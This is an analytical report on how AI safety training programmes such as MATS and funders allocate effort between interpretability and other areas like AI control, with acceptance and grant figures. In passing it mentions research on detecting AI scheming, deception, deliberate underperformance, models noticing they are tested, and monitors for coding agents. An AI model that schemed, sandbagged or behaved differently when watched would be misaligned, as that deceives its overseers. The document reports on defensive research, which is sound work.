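That winter MATS also tried to get fellows to think beyond their own projects. It replaced its usual preparatory course with seven weekly discussions of strategy, including one on how to prioritise AI safety research. The median fellow attended four discussions, and more than half of the fellows would have preferred fewer. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in. The discussions were unlikely to change anyone's research topic, because the fellows had already joined a mentor.

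### Twelve advisers

For winter 2024-25, MATS asked outside expert advisers to rate mentor applicants. MATS says it listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The advisers mostly rated applicants in their own areas. They scored each one from 1 to 10, suggested how many fellows the applicant should have, and noted any conflict of interest. Four advisers reviewed the median applicant.

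MATS generally accepted everyone with an average rating of at least 7. It also took some applicants between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected its panel still had biases. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to the specialists' ratings. The results by subject were as follows.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
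| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| AI agency (theory of how agents behave and interact) | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |

Interpretability had 28% of the applicants but 18% of the accepted mentors. If MATS had picked its 38 mentors at random, interpretability would have got seven or fewer of them about one time in 15. The gap could be due to chance, but MATS had already announced that it wanted to move in this direction, so a deliberate correction is much more likely.

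Six of the panel's 12 advisers worked on interpretability, five of them on the mechanistic kind, so the panel wasn't weighted against the subject. Advisers concentrated on areas they knew, so interpretability researchers probably rated many of the interpretability applicants.

It is harder to tell how much the ratings mattered. Interpretability applicants may have had lower scores, or MATS may have passed over more of those who scored between 5 and 7 because it already had enough interpretability mentors. MATS keeps the scores private, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Low scores wouldn't necessarily reflect badly on the field. A popular subject attracts many would-be mentors, including some with little experience, and an adviser could think highly of interpretability while giving a particular applicant a 4.

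MATS at first described its advisers only in aggregate, by field and type of employer. A commenter objected that this gave readers almost nothing to judge the process by, and asked for names so that somebody would be accountable. MATS answered that it had promised the advisers confidentiality, and that anonymous reviewers can be honest without fear of reprisals, as in academic publishing. The commenter replied that anonymous peer review is a poor model because it is fairly recent and doesn't have a great record, and suggested letting advisers choose to be named.

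MATS later listed 10 of the 12 advisers. They included Nanda; Lee Sharkey, who develops new interpretability methods; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research; and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which is best known for AI control. The list partly addresses the objection, because it shows that the panel included people with very different views of interpretability, but it doesn't let anyone check a decision. Some advisers were also mentors, though MATS ignored any rating they gave to their own application.

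None of this shows that 18% was the right share. The advisers judged applicants one at a time and weren't asked how much of MATS should be interpretability. A panel could rate every mentor accurately and still leave the programme with too many or too few people in one subject.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS is like an index fund because it backs many theories of how to reduce risk instead of betting on one. The comparison doesn't quite fit 2024, when MATS cut back on its most popular subject based on a judgement about what the field needed. An index fund buys more of whatever is already large.

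More recent efforts promote work outside technical research. In its call for applications for winter 2027, MATS features three tracks, none of which includes interpretability: founding and field-building, biosecurity, and policy and governance. MATS may simply be advertising tracks that fewer people have heard of, but it doesn't need to advertise interpretability.

### What Nanda's trainees learn now

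In winter 2023-24, Nanda's trainees started with lectures on the core techniques of mechanistic interpretability and on sparse autoencoders. They discussed four papers in reading groups. One set out a mathematical framework for transformers, another traced how a small model predicts which name should complete a sentence, and two covered the ideas behind sparse autoencoders. The programme already included a debate about whether mechanistic interpretability was useful, but the rest of it trained people to analyse how models work internally.

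According to MATS's profile of Neel Nanda, fellows now start by asking what stands between today's situation and a safe outcome when much more powerful AI arrives. They then look for a part of that problem they can study on current models. Examples include detecting deception and stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested. The profile dates Nanda's growing pessimism about the ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability to mid-2024, and lists AI control and monitoring among his areas, alongside interpretability.

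His application task has changed less. It is still a short piece of interpretability research, though he now suggests spending about 12 hours on it, up from about 10. In August 2025 he told applicants that the ideal entry would teach him something new, and that they should form a hypothesis about a model, collect evidence for and against it, and explain the result clearly. He listed scepticism and pragmatism among the qualities he wanted, and advised people to try the obvious method before a complicated one. An applicant who does this well could probably run a good evaluation too.

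Two projects that Nanda's team supervised at MATS illustrate this. Google DeepMind describes one by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, who wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading clue. They chose a hard version of the problem, in which every training example contained the clue and they weren't allowed to change the data. After several ideas failed, they found the patterns of activation that corresponded to the unwanted concept and deleted them during training, so that the model had to learn something else. The project used a model's internals to develop a better way to train models.

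Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin did something closer to traditional interpretability. They compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it came from, and found that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The ordinary model could also correct itself if made to write "Wait", but it was bad at detecting when to do so. They therefore generated the text with the ordinary model and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is good evidence that they had understood a real difference between the two models.

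The team now also holds projects on very small language models, such as GPT-2 Small, to a higher standard, because the results may be quirks that don't occur in modern systems. One of Nanda's own exercises for beginners uses GPT-2 Small. That is consistent with the higher standard if the exercise is only practice, but a newcomer who keeps doing research at that scale will now find it harder to impress him.

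Nanda has changed the content of his training much more than its size. His changes do much to address the worry that interpretability fellows learn things with little use for safety, but not the worry that MATS has too many of them, since his stream contributes as many as before.

### What other mentors want

Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who has since moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, runs a MATS stream that tests whether interpretability techniques help with safety problems. According to his MATS page, fellows can build new safety tools or measure existing ones against simpler alternatives. He wants people who work fast, and says it helps if they are motivated to make interpretability useful. Only one of the three topics he names, interpreting reasoning models, is clearly interpretability. The other two are finding strange behaviour in ordinary models and training models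 to misbehave so that researchers can study them.

Interpretability mentors seem to have changed the projects they offer more than the way they choose fellows. Across the eight streams in MATS's analysis of its summer 2026 admissions, mathematics was the best predictor of who got onto a list. This is what one would expect if mentors still want theorists, or if they have changed their projects but still choose people in the old way.

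Not all mentors accept the pragmatic method, either. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which produced the Claude Sonnet 4.5 result, finds measurable tasks useful for checking a discovery at the end, but not much help in making one. Christina Lu, whom Lindsey mentored at MATS, began by asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. Her team tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before finding that the model's personas differed mainly in how much they resembled the assistant. That finding gave them their first testable questions, such as whether holding the model close to that character would make it harder to jailbreak.

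Under Google DeepMind's two-week rule, someone would have had to argue several times for continuing that project. Google DeepMind agrees that the project might have failed if the team had looked for measurable tasks from the start. It thinks Lindsey's team can explore without a set goal because it has excellent judgement and is often among the first to study a new model's internals. Most newcomers have neither advantage, so the stricter rule is probably better advice for them.

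MATS itself now similarly says that every fellow in its empirical track should be able to explain why their work meaningfully reduces the risk from the most advanced AI, as well as whether it will produce a successful publication. This requirement targets a weakness critics often see in interpretability, but it applies equally to fellows who write benchmarks.

### Advice to work on something else

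Nanda and his team have also given the clearest public advice to look beyond interpretability. He has said that a newcomer with no strong preference should choose a more neglected area. His team gives more qualified advice to people already in the field, who it says should check that a project needs the skills of interpretability researchers. If it doesn't, the team writes, "perhaps you should do something else!"

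*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains how Nanda's team chooses what to work on. The team lists things that might help advanced AI go well, then narrows the list to those that seem essential, that give interpretability researchers a comparative advantage, and that can already be studied on a real model. It doesn't ask whether the resulting work counts as interpretability, and it wouldn't mind dropping the word from its name.

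This process will tend to move researchers part of the way towards other subjects. In a companion piece on where interpretability researchers can help, Google DeepMind says their advantage in control is limited, but lists several jobs that suit them. They could use probes to build monitors that need little compute. When a monitor raises an alarm, they could investigate whether the model was scheming or merely confused, which would reduce false alarms. They could also try to detect a model that is deliberately underperforming. Researchers who take on these jobs can contribute to control without starting again as beginners.

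The piece also calls the interpretability of reasoning models extremely neglected. Most existing techniques explain how a model produces a single word, but the behaviour that worries people often develops over thousands of words of reasoning. Interpretability as a whole could therefore have too many people while this part of it has too few, which makes "avoid interpretability" rather crude advice. Still, a newcomer has reason to be a little wary when a mentor in a crowded field says his own part of it is neglected.

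Courses have changed more simply, by giving newcomers more kinds of research to compare. ARENA, for example, added evaluations. Beginners who took its earlier course could easily have thought that technical safety research meant interpretability.

### Teams that changed direction

In 2022 Redwood Research was one of about five organisations known for work on mechanistic interpretability. It later made AI control its main subject, perhaps partly because of doubts like those of Ryan Greenblatt, who works there and is sceptical of full reverse-engineering. Redwood's researchers now supervise MATS fellows on control, so the change created places for newcomers in a subject that had very few.

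Apollo Research seems to have moved in the same direction more recently. Its *18-month update* (2024) describes research on both evaluations and interpretability. By the time of its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its main efforts were the science of scheming (AI systems secretly working against their developers), monitoring and governance. It was also building a product that watches coding agents in real time.

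Some of Apollo's interpretability researchers left but stayed in the field. Lee Sharkey went from co-founding Apollo to leading research at Goodfire, according to his MATS profile. Stefan Heimersheim did mechanistic interpretability at Apollo, including work on detecting deception, then joined the research organisation FAR.AI and later Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile. So when an organisation drops interpretability, the field may lose an employer but not many researchers. Two careers can't show how common this is, but they fit Nanda's view that people don't move easily between subfields.

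Google DeepMind instead kept its team and changed the team's work. This is probably less disruptive for experienced researchers, since nobody has to find a new job or learn a new subject from scratch. Newcomers give up much less by going straight into control, so it matters more to them which organisations are offering places.

### Mentors who still want full understanding

Sharkey is among the mentors who still pursue the ambitious goal. He was an early advocate of sparse autoencoders, and his team at Goodfire now works on parameter decomposition. While autoencoders split up a model's activations, parameter decomposition tries to split up its parameters, so that each part corresponds to one operation the network has learned. If it worked, researchers would know what the model does with a concept, not just that the concept is present. The failures of autoencoders therefore count much less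 against Sharkey's current research, though they are a reason to ask for early evidence that the new method is useful.

His employer, Goodfire, gives a broader reason in *Our Series B*, saying it was founded because advanced models make critical decisions while behaving in unpredictable ways that science doesn't understand well. Few people on either side would dispute this, but the two sides disagree about whether anyone can reach a complete enough understanding in time, and whether a partial one would be enough.

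The Alignment Research Center also still recruits through MATS. It wants fellows with a strong mathematical background for its theoretical work. Most fellows work on several projects, and they spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. A fellowship like this draws little talent away from AI control research if the fellow is an excellent mathematician but an average programmer.

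On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd gave another reason to keep some of this research going. Asked whether there was still room for people who want to understand everything, given that it might take decades, Kidd said there was plenty. Many safety researchers hope to build AI systems that can do alignment research, and these could compress decades of work into a short period. The more people understand about a long-term plan beforehand, the easier it will be to hand the work over to those systems.

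This argument supports having a small group better than a large one. People who know the subject deeply have to work out which questions the AI systems should tackle and how to recognise a good answer. But if AI will soon do most of the work, there is less reason to train many newcomers to do it by hand. The argument also supports long-term research in other areas, such as theory, where far fewer people are preparing anything to hand over to AI systems.

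Members of Google DeepMind's team disagree about how much to favour practical work over open-ended science. They would also welcome a complicated method from ambitious interpretability if it demonstrably solved a problem that simpler methods couldn't. A newcomer who wants to join Sharkey or the Alignment Research Center can reasonably do so if they accept that standard, would be unusually good at the work, and know what result would change their mind.

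## How have funders responded?

Funders have kept paying for interpretability but have become more selective about what kind. Since 2025, Open Philanthropy, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences have invited interpretability proposals. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences particularly want methods that outperform simpler ones on a practical task. None of the three says in its call that too many people work in the field. Private investors put $150 million into one interpretability company in a single round, nearly four times what Open Philanthropy expected to spend on its entire 2025 request for technical safety research.

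### Open Philanthropy's priorities

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered 21 research areas and had a budget of about $40 million for five months, with more available if enough good applications came in. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, marked the areas it most wanted to support and those where proposals would face a high bar.

| Group | Areas | Starred | High bar |
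|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Interpretability falls under model transparency, which has a third of the areas (7 of 21) but only an eighth of the starred areas (1 of 8). Adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to break another's safeguards, has five areas, four of them starred. One starred area outside the transparency group, on estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour, also uses a model's activations. Counting it as interpretability would bring the field to 8 of 21 areas and 2 of 8 starred areas, still a smaller share of the starred areas than of the total.

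The areas didn't have separate budgets, so a third of the list doesn't necessarily mean a third of the money (about $13 million). Open Philanthropy also warned that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew well and wasn't an objective ranking. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page for fellows who want to work with the funder, lists interpretability among the specialities of Jake Mendel, a programme officer there. The list may have seven interpretability entries partly because the funder has staff who can judge such proposals.

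The starred transparency area was applications of white-box techniques, which use a model's internals. Applicants had to compare the strongest of these with the strongest black-box techniques, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the request, cites an attempt to reduce a model's bias in which steering with sparse autoencoder features worked no better than careful prompting. The funder wanted researchers to look for situations where prompting and further training fail but white-box steering might succeed, such as when a model hides information even though the prompt tells it not to. Applications closed eight months before Google DeepMind's team announced its pragmatic turn, so researchers who wanted this money had to meet a similar standard before the best-known team in the field publicly adopted it.

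Open Philanthropy put the dagger on designing new models that are easier to understand from the start, and advised anyone considering several areas to choose a different one. It wrote that the topic had historically exerted "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from bad ones. The first reason is close to Nanda's complaint about nerd snipes, but it applies to only one of the seven areas. The second concerns the funder's own expertise rather than a fault in the field.

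The other two areas marked with daggers were conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Some critics want talented people to leave interpretability for these problems. In 2025, those people would have found it harder to get an Open Philanthropy grant for such work than for a study of how well probes work.

Funders' clearest judgement about crowding concerns sparse autoencoders, one method within interpretability. Open Philanthropy called them the most widely studied approach to finding features and wanted research to move beyond them. It preferred substantially different ideas to small changes that improve an established metric. It still offered to fund basic science, including work to reverse-engineer tiny networks completely, as long as the results were likely to teach researchers something new about how networks work.

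It is harder to learn anything from what Open Philanthropy has not funded. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Asya Bergal, who chaired that fund and worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that only one person at Open Philanthropy worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. Bergal warned readers not to conclude that a project wasn't cost-effective just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it. Open Philanthropy later advertised for a grantmaker to specialise in one subfield, and the post *New roles on my team* gives interpretability and alignment theory as examples.

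Coefficient Giving's technical team now also looks for projects itself. According to MATS, fellows who join the team assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects and pitch "important neglected work" to researchers. MATS doesn't say in its description whether any interpretability work qualifies.

### Small grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund matters more to newcomers than its size suggests, because it specialises in early-stage projects and often pays one person for a few months. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it funded 263 of 878 applications, for a total of about $9.1 million, or an average of just under $35,000 each. Longterm Wiki, which republishes grant records, lists a $70,000 grant from the fund in April 2023 for someone to spend six months moving into alignment research through mechanistic interpretability. It also lists $50,000 that month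 for open-source interpretability tools, which make it easier for others to start.

Two managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, explained its priorities in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). They invented typical grants and sorted them into five tiers by how much money the fund would need to raise before funding them. A $120,000 stipend for a year of interpretability research fell in the second-highest tier. A $75,000 project on safety evaluations was one tier lower, close enough to the fund's bar at the time that it might not have been funded.

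That probably doesn't reflect a preference for interpretability. Zhang and Parikh picked real applications at random from each tier and blended them into fictional ones, and the quality of the applicant strongly affected the scores. They may have drawn a weak evaluations applicant by chance.

A later list gives the opposite impression. Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes nine fictionalised projects that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. Only one is plainly an interpretability project, a $6,000 stipend for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing sparse autoencoder features with readable Python programs. The nine projects cost $566,000 in total, so interpretability accounts for 11% of the projects and 1% of the money. Another project, which costs $60,000, is partly about how models represent the past and the future. Including it raises the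 shares to 22% and 12%. We can't infer the fund's view of the field from either pair of figures, because the projects are borderline cases and the fund didn't choose them to represent its spending.

A fund like this can enlarge a popular field even if its managers have no view of that field. The fund paid 30 fellows from MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort to continue their research, and by Kidd's count 44% of that cohort worked on interpretability. If interpretability fellows applied and succeeded at the same rate as the rest of the cohort, about 13 of the 30 grants went to interpretability. The managers could have judged every applicant fairly and still reproduced the mix of subjects MATS had selected.

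No single fund decides who stays in the field, because an interpretability researcher turned down by one can apply to another. Zhang and Parikh name the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund as other grantmakers in the same area.

### The UK's Alignment Project

In July 2025 the UK launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment and control. UK AISI, which runs the fund, wrote that it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, but its list of research areas also included interpretability.

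The likely reason is that AISI saw neglected questions within a popular field. The Alignment Project asked, for instance, whether a lie detector works better when investigators also interrogate the model, and whether it stops working once developers train models against it. It also asked how researchers could interpret models that do much of their reasoning in activations instead of words. AISI knew of no earlier work on some of these questions.

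AISI also invited proposals on a better-known topic, making sparse autoencoders more efficient to train, only months after Google DeepMind's team had deprioritized fundamental work on them. A researcher who wanted to keep improving autoencoders could therefore find an interested funder in 2025, even though Open Philanthropy wanted to diversify.

The first awards came in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 60 projects won funding from a pool of more than 800 applications from 42 countries. New backers had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. AISI didn't break that total down by subject in its announcement. The three projects it described were an AI system designed to be safe from the start, a study of incentives by economists, and a more predictable way to train networks. AISI chose these to show the range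 of the portfolio, so they can't be used to estimate interpretability's share.

UK AISI had expected to open a second round in summer 2026. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The change affects control researchers as much as interpretability researchers.

The fund also channels money from public science agencies. Its backers include UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and government bodies from Canada and Australia. The White House had called for similar research funding a week before the launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. That call signals official interest, but it won't provide money for hiring researchers until an agency turns it into grants.

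### Schmidt Sciences bets on deception

Schmidt Sciences has backed the field most directly, with a 2026 pilot programme for interpretability alone. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, for one to three years, and planned to tell applicants the results in summer 2026. The call gives no target number of grants, but ten would total $3 million to $10 million.

The pilot covers only deceptive behaviour, broadly defined to include flattery, false confidence and tampering with evidence. Applicants must aim to detect it or to steer models away from it, and their tools should outperform methods that have no access to a model's parameters. General auditing tools and uses of interpretability in science are out of scope, as is research on better sparse autoencoders unless it measures the effect on monitoring or steering. The pilot would therefore not fund a newcomer who mainly wants to find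 out how a network does arithmetic.

Schmidt Sciences invited negative results showing that ordinary training consistently beats interpretability-based steering. Its *AI Interpretability* describes a related competition in which teams use interpretability tools to look for deceptive behaviour they haven't been told about. The organisers want to know whether the tools work when nobody can tune them to a known answer. Google DeepMind had a similar doubt about Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment.

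Schmidt Sciences may invest significantly more if the pilot produces meaningful progress, so it evidently doesn't regard the field as full. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* (2026), its broader call for research, allows much larger projects, of up to $5 million or more, and can also fund some topics related to interpretability. The funding limits for individual projects therefore don't show how Schmidt Sciences divides its budget.

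Other programmes asked for work on topics other than interpretability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants, worth more than $5 million in total, from a fund backed by the AI industry. The fund called for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluations of AI agents, and synthetic content. One grant pays Apollo Research to build black-box monitors for scheming. The fund may have thought interpretability had enough money, or it may never have discussed the question.

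### Private money

Companies pay most of the people who work full-time on interpretability. In McAleese's 2025 count, Anthropic and Goodfire alone employed 57% of the staff at interpretability organisations, so more than half would still have had a salary if every charitable funder had stopped supporting interpretability that year.

Goodfire has since raised much more. In February 2026 it announced a $150 million investment that valued the whole company at $1.25 billion. Bloomberg's Rebecca Torrence, in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, put the company's total funding at $209 million. Anthropic had invested earlier, its first direct investment in another company, according to Longterm Wiki.

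Goodfire listed four uses for its work: model design, scientific discovery, basic research and alignment. It has used interpretability to halve the rate at which a language model makes things up. It also found a new class of possible signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model built by another company, Prima Mente. Both results are valuable, but neither does much to stop an AI system from working against its operators. Goodfire didn't announce how it would divide the $150 million among the four uses.

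Goodfire's investors have commercial reasons to care about whether its interpretability tools are useful for developing AI. When the company raised its first $7 million, a partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners predicted in Goodfire's announcement that the tools would become a basic part of AI development. If so, customers would pay for them whether or not they reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

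Private and charitable funding overlap, though. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or 21%, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in Goodfire's latest funding round.

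### Should charities leave it to investors?

A charitable funder could draw two opposite conclusions from Goodfire's success. One is that others now pay for interpretability, so another grant to the field adds less than it used to, and the money should go to something like control. The other is that commercial money pays for products, which leaves the safety questions as short of funding as before. Companies might even slow work on those questions by hiring the people doing it.

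The difference can be large. Suppose interpretability has a weight of 20% in the earlier model, which makes its 122 researchers almost exactly the right number. Suppose also that Goodfire spends $50 million, a third of its $150 million, over three years on research that a safety funder would also have wanted. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, that pays for 33 more people. The table compares this with two less helpful outcomes.

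| What the investment does | People on safety-relevant interpretability | Value of one more, compared with other safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for 33 extra safety-relevant researchers | 155 | 0.78 |
| Pays only for product work by new people | 122 | 0.99 |
| Moves 20 existing researchers to product work | 102 | 1.18 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same investment could be a reason for a charity to give either less or more to interpretability. Which it is depends on what the company's researchers work on, and that can't be determined from the size of the funding round.

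Some evidence supports the first conclusion. Lee Sharkey's work on parameter decomposition at Goodfire is basic research with no obvious customer, and Open Philanthropy had suggested the same general approach to applicants in 2025. In June 2026 Goodfire also published research on detecting when a model recognizes that it is being tested, a problem safety researchers care about a great deal. A charity that assumed companies would never pay for such work could easily fund research that a company was already funding.

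The second conclusion is more convincing for work that a company has little reason to do. A business that sells interpretability tools gains nothing from a study showing that a good prompt works as well. It also has less reason than a university to build a benchmark that its competitors can use. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for interpretability benchmarks, and Schmidt Sciences restricted its pilot to universities, national laboratories and non-profit research organisations. Whether or not they had Goodfire in mind, both offered money for work that investors are least likely to fund.

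Open Philanthropy explicitly took commercial incentives into account for one topic. It wanted very small language models that do most of their thinking in readable text. Because AI companies were already building models that reason at length in words, proposals had to go further in this direction than commercial researchers had an incentive to go. A charity could apply the same test to every interpretability applicant by asking whether a company would pay for the project anyway.

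That test has a weakness, because investors can change their minds. Goodfire may cut its basic research if customers only want monitors and better training data, and by then the academic groups that could have continued it may have lost their staff. A funder that values the research could reasonably support a few of these groups even while Goodfire funds much the same work.
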